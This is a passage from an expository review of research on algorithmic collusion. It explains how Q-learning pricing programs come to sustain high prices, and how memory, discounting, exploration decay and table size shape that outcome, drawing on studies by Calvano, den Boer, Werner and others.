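The average profit gain was 0.76. In otherwise identical markets with visible outputs, it was 0.84 when demand was constant and 0.80 when demand was random. Hiding the outputs while keeping demand constant raised it from 0.84 to 0.90, perhaps because each program had a smaller table and could explore each cell more often. Allowing for these effects, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring lowers the profit gain by about 0.09.

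A temporary price war is hard to organize with one period of memory because the programs have no record of how long the war has lasted. For example, two sellers might each produce 75 if the last price was above 130 and 100 otherwise. Once the price falls below 130, both produce 100, which brings the price to 90 or 110, so they keep producing 100 indefinitely.

On average, the learned policies avoid this trap by making the response depend on how low the price is. After the price falls, a seller produces more, but not enough to keep the price that low. The price rises a little, the next response is milder, and output gradually returns to normal without the seller having to track how much time has passed.

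Calzolari and colleagues tested the policies by forcing one seller to expand its output while they held demand fixed. The other seller expanded too, but less strongly when demand was high, a case in which the price fall could have come from a bad demand shock. The policies also start a price war after a real demand shock when neither seller has deviated. Green and Porter had argued that such price wars are necessary, since a seller could otherwise pass off its own cheating as weak demand.

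This response is harder to explain as ordinary re-optimizing than a price cut in the logit market, where a seller that cares only about current profit charges less when its rival charges less. In this market, such a seller's best output is half of what remains after subtracting the rival's output from average demand, so it should produce less when its rival produces more. Under the learned rule it produces more, but that rule is an average over 1,000 sessions, and the individual policies varied considerably. Calzolari and colleagues also do not report how often the forced expansion lost money.

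### Programs and people in the same market

None of these simulations shows whether programs collude more than people would. Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* compares the two in the same simple market. Sixty computerized buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. Two or three sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, production costs nothing, and the cheapest seller serves everyone. The competitive benchmark is 1, and the monopoly price is 4.

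With so few prices, the learned policies were easy to read, and Werner could identify the most successful one as win-stay, lose-shift. If two sellers with this rule hold a price of 4, each earns 120 per round. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180 once. If both then charge 1 for one round, the undercutter earns 30 instead of 120. At a discount factor of 0.95, it is 25.5 worse off than if it had held the price at 4.

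Werner identified the "most successful" programs by multiplying their average expected profit over all states by the share of states in which they played a best reply. This score favours forgiving strategies, which recover from deviations, over grim trigger. But similar strategies also scored highest when average profit was replaced with profit in the state where the programs settled and the best-reply factor was kept.

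To compare the algorithms with people, Werner recruited 313 participants online in 2021. Some passively received an algorithm's profits, so that the active players would not treat the algorithm as a seller with nobody behind it. The active players played three repeated games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. In the mixed markets, they faced a frozen policy and knew which sellers used it, but not how it had learned.

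Markets with two programs sustained higher prices than any two-seller market that included a person. Prices were similar whether a person competed against a program or another person. Three-seller markets with one program were more competitive than all-human ones. Prices could exceed the all-human level when most sellers used a program, particularly while the people were inexperienced.

The people played 53 rounds in all, while Werner counted a program as trained only after its policy had stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods. The experiment therefore compares trained programs with near-beginners, which may be realistic for a seller who buys pricing software. It also shows that a program that keeps prices high with its training partner may not do so with people, whose responses to it varied widely.

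## Memory and discounting

A forced price cut shows how trained programs respond to each other. Another test is to train programs without something that punishment requires, such as memory or patience, and see whether prices fall.

A program with no memory has a single state, so its table is one row of 15 estimates. It cannot punish because it charges the same price whatever its rival did last period. A fully short-sighted program, one with δ = 0, can see its rival's last price and respond to it, but no rival can deter it, because punishment lowers later profits and the update rule gives those profits no weight. Two sellers with either limitation cannot sustain a high price, and in equilibrium both charge the competitive price or an adjacent price on the grid.

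### The two controls

Calvano and colleagues used both cases as controls. Their memoryless programs reached an average profit gain of 0.185, compared with 0.85 for programs that remember one period. Rounding on the price grid alone would give a gain of about 0.12. The two memoryless programs in a session both played best replies only 27 percent of the time, but the average loss from imperfect replies was 1.3 percent. Short-sighted programs with one period of memory also ended with small profit gains.

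In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues repeated the controls in a harsher market, where the two products are identical, each unit costs 1 and buyers pay up to 2. With random exploration, the memoryless programs almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest grid price above cost, and never settled more than one grid step above it. With 100 prices on the grid, they priced almost exactly at cost. Programs with one period of memory also priced competitively when δ was low, but earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when δ was high.

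Calvano and colleagues argue that because their programs learn to price competitively when nothing else is rational, they must have learned something more sophisticated if they price high in other conditions. This argument works best if each control differs from the main experiment in only one respect, but the memoryless control in the 2020 study differs in several. Besides removing memory, Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0, raised the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.25 and made exploration fade 25 times faster. They did this because a table of 15 cells needs little exploration and δ does not affect which price is best when the rival cannot respond. But δ does affect how an agent learns, even without memory, so a memoryless control at δ = 0.95 would have been a closer comparison.

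Memoryless and short-sighted programs also set high prices in some other set-ups, so the controls support the punishment explanation only for programs that explore the way the programs tested here did.

### What one remembered period can encode

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) notes that programs need past prices in their state to detect and punish deviations. But a state that holds only one past period does not show how long a price war has lasted.

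They can avoid this problem by giving each period of the war its own price. Suppose both sellers follow this rule on the 15-price grid:

- After both charged 1.93, charge 1.93.
- After both charged 1.47, charge 1.54.
- After both charged 1.54, charge 1.93.
- After any other pair of prices, charge 1.47.

A cut from 1.93 now leads to one period at 1.47, one at 1.54 and then a return to 1.93. The sellers use the last pair of prices to track how far the price war has progressed, and any unexpected price during the war restarts it. At δ = 0.95, neither seller gains by departing from the rule in any state. The best cut from 1.93 earns a seller about 0.077 extra, and the war then costs it 0.189 in discounted profit. The two-price game has too few price pairs to track a war's progress this way, so price wars in its equilibria last either one period or forever.

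Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked that the standard table can represent punishment by writing two rules into it by hand. Under both rules, the agent charges the competitive price when the rival's last price was below a threshold. Under the forgiving rule, the agent returns to the high price as soon as the rival does. The grim rule also depends on the agent's own last price, so once the agent has charged the competitive price, it does so permanently. They ran both rules against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then returned to the high price. The agent punished for five periods under the forgiving rule and never stopped under the grim rule.

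A family of results called folk theorems underlies these examples. In the usual version, players remember the whole history of the game, and if they are patient enough, almost any payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the others could force on it. Mehmet Barlo, Guilherme Carmona and Hamid Sabourian proved versions for bounded memory, in 2009 for games with infinitely many actions and in 2016 for games with finitely many. Calvano and colleagues cite both to argue that a large number of states may make up for a short memory.

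Those theorems concern what is possible for players who already have the right strategies. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) extends the idea to programs that learn with finite recall. However, Xu and Zhao (2024) point out in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that convergence in this result is local, meaning that the programs must start from particular conditions and learn slowly. Q-learning may therefore fail to find a punishment strategy even when its table is large enough to store one.

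### The cost of a larger table

In the standard experiment, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.57 when Calvano and colleagues let the programs remember two periods instead of one. A longer memory should make punishment easier, because a rule can then keep track of time and of who deviated. But it also added two prices to the state, which made the table 225 times larger, while the amount of exploration stayed the same.

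The table below compares this experiment with others that enlarged the Q-table in different ways. The third column shows how often random exploration alone updates each Q-table cell, calculated with Calvano and colleagues' formula.

| Experiment | Cells per table | Random updates per cell | Average profit gain | Sessions in which a forced cut did not pay | Periods until prices recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
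| Two sellers, 15 prices | 3,375 | 22 | 0.85 | 94% | 6 |
| Three sellers | 50,625 | 1 | 0.64 | 88% | 12 |
| Three sellers, more exploration | 50,625 | 17 | 0.75 | 91% | 8 |
| Four sellers | 759,375 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 90% | 18 |
| Two sellers, two-period memory | 759,375 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 44% | 24 |
| Two sellers, 50 prices | 125,000 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 93% | 13 |
| Two sellers, 100 prices | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 99% | 23 |

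Each additional seller makes the table 15 times larger, so part of the fall in profit gain with three and four sellers comes from less thorough learning. With three sellers, extra exploration and a lower learning rate recovered about half of the lost profit gain.

Table size does not fully explain the results, however. Four sellers with one period of memory and two sellers with two periods have equally large tables and almost the same profit gain, but a forced price cut was unprofitable in 90 percent of the four-seller sessions and only 44 percent of the two-period sessions. With two periods of memory, the rival lowered its price by an average of 3 percent, compared with 13 percent in the main experiment. So in more than half of the two-period sessions, the programs kept prices up without making even a one-period cut unprofitable.

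The third column leaves out updates from greedy play, which are concentrated near the prices a pair settles on. Far from those prices, many cells in the larger tables keep their starting values. In a state it has never visited, an agent on the 15-price grid charges 1.58, because the starting values are calculated for a rival that prices at random, and 1.58 is the best reply to that. A low price in a state far from the settled prices may therefore be left over from the start of training.

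Memory has mixed effects in other markets too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024), sellers use programs to set prices for separate segments of a market. The programs colluded much less when they could remember both sellers' last prices and the previous customer's segment than when they could not. In Klein's sequential market, agents need to see only the rival's current price. Adding the agent's own last price to the state raised profits moderately, but agents took longer to learn and played best replies less often.

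### Finer price grids

A finer price grid enlarges the table but doesn't change buyers or costs. Two studies of its effect seem to conflict. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

Part of the gap arises because the two studies use different scales. If both sellers charge the same price, a collusion index of 0.64 corresponds to a profit gain of 0.84, and an index of 0.24 corresponds to 0.37. On the profit scale, the two studies' results are therefore close at 15 prices but differ at 100, where the gain is 0.70 in one study and about 0.37 in the other.

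The length of training probably explains much of the rest. Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its policies were stable, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for two million periods on every grid. That is about 600 periods per cell with 15 prices, two with 100 prices and a quarter of a period with 200.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that the programs learned very little about each other on the finest grids. A collusion index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best reply to a rival that prices at random. The standard deviation across pairs fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200, so practically every pair ended at the same price. If the pairs had coordinated through their own histories, prices would probably differ from pair to pair, as they do with 15 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that prices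 remain supracompetitive even with 200 grid points, but those prices need not reflect coordination.

Both studies kept the amount of exploration fixed as the grid became finer, so neither shows what the programs would learn on a fine grid with enough exploration to fill the table.

### How prices change with the discount factor

Grim trigger provides a benchmark for how patient sellers must be. In the two-price game, where a seller can undercut only by dropping to 1.473, its threshold discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P), is 0.21.

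The 15-price grid offers a better undercut. If both sellers charge 1.93, each earns 0.3375, and a seller that cuts to 1.66 earns 0.4140. If both then charge 1.47 forever, each earns 0.2202. The threshold is

(0.4140 − 0.3375)/(0.4140 − 0.2202) ≈ 0.39.

If the sellers revert to 1.51 instead, the punishment is milder and the threshold rises to 0.43. Calvano and colleagues give a figure of about 0.40.

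When programs were trained at many values of δ, the profit gain dropped smoothly as δ fell, from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, close to what rounding on the grid could produce. Theory predicts a drop, but this one began well before δ reached 0.40. In theory, more collusion was also possible at low δ than the programs achieved. Grim trigger could sustain a price of 1.78, with a profit gain of 87 percent, at any δ above about 0.23.

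The learned punishments are milder and shorter than grim trigger, which may explain some of the difference. If both sellers respond to a cut from 1.78 by charging 1.54 for one period and then returning to 1.78, the best cut is unprofitable only if δ is above 0.44.

The profit gain unexpectedly rose again below δ = 0.35, though it stayed small. It declined when δ came very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly. Klein found the same decline near 1 in the sequential market, and one-shot competitive pricing when δ was low. Between these extremes, a higher δ brought higher profits but fewer runs in which both programs played best replies. That drop in best replies would not be expected if patience only made collusion more worthwhile for programs that optimize well.

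Eschenbaum and Meylahn repeated the sweep in 2026 on a 15-price grid that includes the exact competitive and monopoly prices. They trained 1,800 pairs of programs for one million periods each. The average profit gain was 0.20 at both δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, then rose to 0.23 at 0.5, 0.34 at 0.7, 0.57 at 0.9 and 0.65 at 0.95. The upturn at low δ did not reappear. Even at δ = 0.1, the programs earned as much as two sellers charging between one and two grid steps above the competitive price. The gain of 0.65 at δ = 0.95 is lower than the original 0.85, perhaps because training stopped too soon, since sessions in the original experiment took more than 1.5 million periods on average to settle.

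### Patience and learning speed

In Q-learning, δ determines how much future profit is worth, but it also affects how quickly the estimates move, which complicates all these sweeps.

Suppose an agent earns the same profit π in every period and its estimate has settled at π/(1 − δ). The latest profit contributes απ to each update, so its weight relative to the estimate is α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95, 0.0975 at δ = 0.35 and 0.15 at δ = 0. Reducing δ from 0.95 to 0 makes the agent respond 20 times as strongly to its latest profit. Calvano and colleagues think this explains the upturn at low δ, because fast updating can disrupt learning while the rival is still exploring.

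Xu and Zhao found another effect by splitting the update into two parts. For a program without memory, the change in the estimate Q(a) after charging price a is

α(1 − δ) × [π/(1 − δ) − Q(a)] + αδ × [max Q − Q(a)].

The first part moves the estimate towards the value of earning the agent's latest profit forever. The second part moves it towards the agent's highest estimate for any price. This second part is zero when the agent charges its greedy price, so it matters only during exploration. With δ = 0.95, it has 19 times the weight of the first part, so trying a price that earns nothing can still raise that price's estimate.

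Xu and Zhao studied memoryless programs in markets where the cheaper seller serves everyone. They proved that if the programs keep exploring at a very low rate, only competitive pricing survives in the long run. In their simulations, however, the time needed to reach competitive pricing grew very rapidly with δ. The programs undercut each other until one reaches a low price whose value it overestimates. When it earns less than it estimated, it abandons that price, and both programs raise their prices again. Each round lowers the inflated estimates a little, but exploring unprofitable prices raises them again, by more when δ is high.

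In a simulation of limited length, these programs can therefore price high when δ is high and competitively when δ is low, although none of them can punish. Xu and Zhao thus showed that prices can rise with δ without deterrence. They used identical products and constant exploration, so their result does not establish that slow learning causes the high prices in the standard experiment.

Adjusting the learning rate cannot fully remove the problem. To keep α(1 − δ) at 0.0075 while reducing δ from 0.95 to 0.35, a researcher would have to lower α from 0.15 to about 0.012. But αδ, the weight of the second part, would then fall from 0.1425 to 0.004. No change in δ can leave both weights the same, because together they determine α and δ. Other algorithms have related difficulties. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that Decentralized Q-learning, which updates policies in batches, needs larger batches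 to converge as δ rises.

A discount-factor sweep is better at ruling out deterrence than at proving it. If prices had stayed as high at δ = 0, deterrence could not have been the reason. Prices fell, which is consistent with deterrence but also with a change in how the programs learn. A stronger test would run the same sweep on programs with and without memory. Programs without memory cannot punish, so only the additional rise in prices among programs with memory would be evidence of punishment.

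*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) avoids the confound by using programs that maximize average profit per period, so their training does not involve δ. δ is used only afterwards, to calculate whether a forced price cut is profitable. Lowering δ makes more cuts profitable, and at δ = 0 every cut that raises immediate profit is profitable, but the policies and the prices they produce do not change.

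## How the decay of exploration lets cooperation form

A threat deters a learner only if the rival is likely to carry it out. While the rival is still exploring, it often departs from its own policy, so it may lower its price without provocation or keep it high after an undercut. The thresholds for δ in the two-price game, 0.21 for grim trigger and 0.27 for win-stay, lose-shift, were derived assuming that the rival never acts at random, which becomes roughly true only late in training. Den Boer and colleagues therefore worked out which of the 256 pairs of policies are equilibria at each level of exploration ε. Both players always charging low is an equilibrium at every ε. Both playing grim trigger, or both playing win-stay, lose-shift, is an equilibrium only once ε is low enough, and no other pair is an equilibrium at any ε.

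### What random moves do to a threat

Suppose both sellers use win-stay, lose-shift and both charged the high price last period. With probability ε the rival picks at random, and half of its random picks happen to agree with its rule, so it departs from the rule with probability ε/2. A seller that charges low instead of high gains on average

(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)

in the current period. The cost comes one period later, and its discounted value is

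δ(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)].

The term in square brackets is the difference in expected profit between a period in which the rule prescribes high prices and one in which it prescribes low prices. Random moves shrink this difference, because a cooperating seller sometimes gets S instead of R and a seller in a price war sometimes gets T instead of P. The factor (1 − ε) is how much an undercut increases the probability of a price war. The undercut raises it from ε/2, the chance that the rival cuts its price by accident, to 1 − ε/2.

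The table gives both amounts for the pricing game at δ = 0.95.

| Exploration ε | Gain from undercutting now | Discounted loss next period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.082 |
| 0.292 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0 |

The two sides are equal at ε = 0.292, which is den Boer and colleagues' threshold for win-stay, lose-shift. Above this threshold, undercutting is more profitable even against a rival that follows the rule. The calculation excludes the seller's own future random moves because the Q-learning update values future periods as if the agent will choose its best price from the next period on.

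Grim trigger deters undercutting at higher exploration rates, up to ε = 0.515, because an undercut forfeits all the cooperation that would have followed. At that rate, the rival would end cooperation by accident after about four periods on average, so a seller loses little by ending it first.

Because exploration decays on a fixed schedule, the period in which it reaches each threshold can be calculated. Den Boer and colleagues used β = 0.0001, which makes exploration decay 25 times faster than in the 15-price experiment, since two prices need less exploring. At this rate, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium in period 6,633 and win-stay, lose-shift in period 12,308. Their simulations closely matched these predictions. The share of pairs in which both sellers always charge the low price rose until about period 6,633. Pairs using grim trigger then slowly began to appear, while the share using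 win-stay, lose-shift was negligible until period 12,308.

Den Boer and colleagues also proved a similar result for any number of prices. If ε is close enough to 1, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the price that is best against a random rival, regardless of what happened last period. The point at which cooperative equilibria appear with 15 prices is unknown, but at the standard β of 0.000004, ε takes about 308,000 periods to fall to 0.292. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* explains the length of training in the same way. Visiting every cell of the 15-price table 20 times would take 67,500 periods of random play, but training a pair takes about a million, because neither seller can learn a collusive reply to a rival that prices at random.

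### From low prices to high ones

Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, the learners still have to find it. In most runs, both sellers' estimates favour the low price in every state at period 12,308. For cooperation to form, each seller's estimates must come to favour the high price after a period in which both charged it.

Two sellers whose greedy choice is always low reach that state only if both explore in the same period and both happen to pick the high price. The probability is ε²/4, or about once every 47 periods at period 12,308 and once every 12,000 periods at period 40,000. What they charge in the next period determines how the estimates move:

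- If both charge low, the seller's estimate for the low price falls, which favours cooperation.
- If both charge high, its estimate for the high price rises, which also favours cooperation.
- If it charges high and its rival charges low, its estimate for the high price falls.
- If it charges low and its rival charges high, its estimate for the low price rises.

It can take several visits to this state before one seller's estimate for the high price exceeds its estimate for the low price, and by then the other seller may still favor the low price. A seller that switches alone earns S each time the two return to this state, and its estimate for the high price falls again. For cooperation to form, both have to switch at nearly the same time.

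If both sellers charge the high price after "both high", they return to the same state in the next period. They then update their estimates for that state almost continuously, and the estimate for the high price climbs towards 6.75. An unlucky series of random moves can still undo the switch to high prices, but this becomes less likely as exploration fades.

The opportunities to start cooperating also run out as exploration decays. A pair that still always charges the low price in period 12,308 can expect about 107 more periods in which both happen to explore the high price, however long the run continues, while a pair still doing so in period 40,000 can expect fewer than one.

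### Where 1,000 runs ended

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs with δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15. The shares below come from their 2022 working paper.

| Final pair of policies | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Both use win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both use grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always charge low | 3.6% |
| Any other pair (not an equilibrium) | about 53% |

The first seller ended with win-stay, lose-shift in 43 percent of runs, close to the figure for both sellers, so its partner nearly always had the rule as well. The match was weaker for grim trigger, which the first seller ended with in 4.1 percent of runs and both sellers ended with in 2.4 percent.

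Calvano and colleagues wrote that Q-learners "systematically" learn to collude. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that they do not, if the word means that they do so with probability one, though few people would use it that strictly. A pair of policies drawn at random would be the win-stay, lose-shift pair one time in 256, and the learners reached that pair about a hundred times as often. Still, more than half of the runs did not end there.

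The 53 percent may also include runs with punishment, because the equilibrium test covers states that the pair never visits. If one seller uses grim trigger and the other win-stay, lose-shift, both keep the high price and neither can gain by undercutting. The pair still fails the test because, after both have charged the low price, the grim-trigger seller should return to the high price but doesn't. Den Boer and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining pairs are like this.

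By the end of training, both sellers charged the high price in about 75 percent of periods, but only 43 percent of runs had reached a cooperative equilibrium. Some pairs of sellers must therefore be keeping prices high even though their strategies are not, strictly speaking, an equilibrium.

### Slower, faster and constant exploration

If a shortage of chance coincidences is what limits cooperation, slower decay of exploration should help, and up to a point it does. The third column of the next table is calculated for a pair that still always charges low at the point when win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium.

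| β | Period in which ε reaches 0.292 | Expected later periods in which both explore the high price | Share ending in grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,230,860 | 10,700 | 0.55 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 123,086 | 1,070 | 0.54 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 107 | 0.46 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 11 | 0.16 |
| 10⁻² | 123 | 1 | 0.01 |

The 0.46 has a margin of about 0.03, so it is consistent with the 43 percent in the main simulation. Almost no pairs learn to cooperate when one coincidence is expected, but nearly half do when a hundred are expected. Beyond a thousand, extra time adds almost no cooperation, so a shortage of chances can't be why the other 45 percent fail at the slowest setting.

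Den Boer and colleagues started exploration at 0.292 instead of 1 to skip the early phase, when no cooperative equilibrium exists. The share of pairs reaching win-stay, lose-shift fell from 41 to about 36 percent, so the early random play seems to help. They also tried holding the exploration rate ε at 0.1 throughout. The threat of punishment is still strong at that rate, with a loss of 0.082 against a gain of 0.034, yet far fewer pairs learned to cooperate over 80,000 periods.

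Den Boer and colleagues argue that learning this slow makes the result commercially irrelevant. At δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. A learner in the 15-price experiment prices at random for at least 164 of those periods, on average. A more patient firm would care about later profits, and at δ = 0.999975 the horizon is just over 400,000 periods. But in the two-price game the share of cooperative equilibria falls to zero as δ approaches 1, possibly because the estimates then have to climb very far from their starting values before exploration ends. The 2026 version in *Management Science* keeps the conclusion about commercial irrelevance and adds that both firms must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which to den Boer and colleagues suggests an explicit agreement.

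The argument is good when a firm trains its program in the live market, but weaker when the firm trains it in a simulation first, because the firm then loses no money in the early periods. In both cases, the schedules still need to match. *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) studies firms that strategically choose their programs' exploration levels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and finds in simulations that this choice hampers collusion.

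Den Boer and colleagues go further and call the cooperative equilibria "pre-programmed", because they follow from the designer's choice of states, prices and decaying exploration. Those choices do explain why the cooperative equilibria exist, but they also leave always charging low as an equilibrium, and they don't specify which equilibrium a pair will learn.

### What has been proved

Simulations can show that learners often reach win-stay, lose-shift, but not that they must. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that they will under certain conditions. The main condition is self-play, in which both players use and update a single shared table. They start by always defecting, and the proof first assumes that they never explore.

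The argument has three steps, given here with the numbers for the pricing game at δ = 0.95.

1. Both sellers charge low every period, so the only cell that changes is the one for charging low after "both low". It sinks towards 4.46, the value of earning P forever. If the untouched estimate for the high price in that state started above 4.46, the low price eventually drops below it, and both sellers switch to high.
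2. They now alternate. After both charged low they charge high, and after both charged high they charge low. The estimate for charging low after "both high" moves towards 5.57, the value of alternating forever. If the untouched estimate for the high price in that state started above 5.57, the sellers eventually switch there too. They have reached win-stay, lose-shift.
3. They charge high every period, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 6.75. It must have started below that value, so nothing pushes the sellers away again.

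The estimates for the high price therefore have to start fairly optimistic. Calvano and colleagues' starting values, 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low price in every state, are enough for the first step but not the second. Two sellers that shared a table with those values and never explored would alternate between high and low prices forever. In the pricing experiments, random exploration has to bring about the second step, which the starting values do in the proof.

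The shared table also removes the hardest part of the problem, which is that a seller switching to the high price alone would be undercut. Two sellers with one table change strategy in the same period, so neither switches alone. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, since the theorem does not cover independently trained learners.

The guarantee is weaker when the players explore. If exploration and the learning rate are both small enough, then with high probability the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating rule from the second step. The alternating rule is not an equilibrium. In the accompanying simulations, cooperation disappeared when each player made the non-greedy choice a fifth of the time, which is consistent with noise weakening the threat of punishment.

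*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) gives a more general result for learners with separate policies. The long-run policies of the algorithms it covers correspond to stable points of a differential equation. In a market where sellers choose quantities, whether they can learn the one-shot competitive outcome depends on which state variables they observe. The paper also gives conditions under which the policies reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability and never reach the competitive one. This result is closer to the pricing experiments, but it covers a different family of algorithms from tabular Q-learning and doesn't establish how often collusion occurs or how long it takes.

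### Noise that helps

Learners begin cooperating through chance coincidences, so less noise in learning might be expected to reduce cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) tested this in the prisoner's dilemma in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. Their learners resemble Q-learners, but the update averages over the agent's own possible next choices, including random ones, instead of assuming it will make the best one. The learners explore at a constant rate.

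Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by updating every estimate with its exact average error, so that chance entered only through the starting tables. At most 40 to 50 percent of starting tables led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when exploration and the learning rate were both below about 0.1. They then restored the noise by having agents learn from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 periods of experience, and the share in win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80 percent.

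The shares of pairs in the grim trigger and mutual defection equilibria first grew and then shrank, while the share in win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge pairs from the first two more easily. This is plausible because two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover from an accident within two periods.

With a constant ε of 0.01 and ordinary one-step updates, Barfuss and Meylahn's agents ended up cooperating almost always, though this took on the order of a million periods. Den Boer and colleagues got a poor result with constant exploration, but their settings were quite different. They explored ten times as much and stopped after 80,000 periods. A failed attempt at cooperation also leads to a larger loss in their game. If mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, a seller who is undercut loses 0.92 in the pricing game,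 while the loss is only 0.2 in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulation. Given enough time, a little permanent exploration may well be better for cooperation than exploration that decays, but nobody has shown this for the pricing game.

### What learners stop finding out

But as exploration fades, the learners also visit fewer states. Once a pair in the 15-price market has settled on constant prices, it visits the same one of the 225 states in almost every period and doesn't update its estimates for the other 224.

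After a million periods at the standard setting, each seller can expect to make about 4,600 more random choices, however long training continues. These will still include a fair number of single price cuts. But a seller that would not choose to undercut twice in a row must explore in two consecutive periods to learn what happens when it does, and it can expect to do that only about 42 more times. There are 225 possible sequences of two prices, so the seller will never try most of them against its rival's mature policy. It tried them many times earlier, when the rival was pricing largely at random and responded quite differently.

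Greedy play corrects overestimates of a price's value, because the agent charges that price and earns less than expected. If the agent underestimates a price's value, the estimate stays too low until the agent happens to try that price while exploring.

If a seller's rival in the two-price game always charges the high price and never punishes, the seller should undercut, because undercutting in every period is worth 7.36 and cooperating is worth 6.75. But the seller's estimate for the low price after "both high" may still be at its starting value of 5.908. Each try closes 15 percent of the gap, so even if all its other estimates were correct, the seller would have to charge the low price six times before that price looked better. With β = 0.0001, it can expect fewer than five more random low prices after period 70,000, so it will probably keep charging the high price even though nothing deters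 it from undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain collusion in the 15-price market in a similar way, concluding that it survives because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) had reached a similar diagnosis for a different market, where programs operate batteries, buying and selling electricity based on past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could be the cause. They also found that a regulator could bring the market closer to the socially desirable outcome by requiring decentralized learning or by intervening while the programs learned. Calvano and colleagues also attribute the high prices that Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 to exploration fading so quickly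 that it undermined learning.

More exploration would correct mistakes like that of the seller with the unresponsive rival, but it also gives pairs more chances to discover a rule that does deter undercutting. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations, slowing the decay from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ raised the share of cooperative equilibria from 1 to 54 percent. The threats in this game disappear if the exploration rate stays above 0.515 permanently, but a firm would be unlikely to accept a program that sets more than half of its prices at random.

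## High prices without punishment

Programs that lack memory or ignore future profit cannot sustain high prices by punishment. In Calvano and colleagues' controls, such programs priced close to the competitive level, but in several other set-ups, learners with the same limitations have kept prices far above it.

### Sellers that forget

Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, reported high prices without punishment twelve years before Calvano and colleagues' main study. Their sellers choose how much to produce, so they raise the price by producing less. The market price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4 to produce. Two sellers produce 24 units in total under one-shot competition and 18 under joint monopoly.

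The sellers explored using a softmax rule, choosing each quantity with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the seller's estimate for that quantity and τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the choices are nearly random, and at a low one the seller almost always picks the quantity with the highest estimate. The temperature fell from 1,000 to about 0.05 over a million periods.

The table gives profit gains for a learning rate of 0.5, calculated from the joint profits in Waltman (2011), *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*.

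| Type of seller | Two sellers | Six sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| One period of memory, δ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| One period of memory, δ = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Only the sellers in the last row could have deterred one another. They earned slightly more than the others when the market had two sellers, but less than sellers with no memory when it had six. Punishment can therefore explain only a small part of the profit in this market.

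Waltman and Kaymak explain the rest with a simplified version in which two memoryless sellers each choose to produce either 12 units, the competitive amount, or 10. Each earns 144 if both produce 12 and 160 if both produce 10. If they choose differently, the one producing 10 earns 140 and the other earns 168.

One seller's experiment can end cooperation, but both sellers must experiment in the same period to start it. That seems to favour competition, which Waltman reports is the usual outcome when the exploration rate is fixed. Under softmax, however, the chance of an experiment is roughly e^(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the seller's two estimates. While both cooperate by producing 10, the gap is usually about 160 − 144 = 16. While both compete by producing 12, it is usually no more than 144 − 140 = 4. At a temperature of 1, the probability that a given seller abandons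 cooperation is about e⁻¹⁶, while the probability that both try it together is about e⁻⁸, or about 3,000 times higher. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of time the sellers spend cooperating approaches one.

The proof also requires a high learning rate, because one joint experiment has to raise the estimate for producing 10 from about 140 to above 144, which happens only if α > 0.2. In the full simulations, the profit gain for two memoryless sellers was only 0.31 at α = 0.05.

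This mechanism does not carry over to every market. In the two-price game with logit demand, the gap while cooperating (R − P = 0.115) would have to be more than twice the gap while competing (P − S = 0.105), but it is only slightly larger. One joint experiment would also be enough only if α were above 0.48, and the usual value is 0.15.

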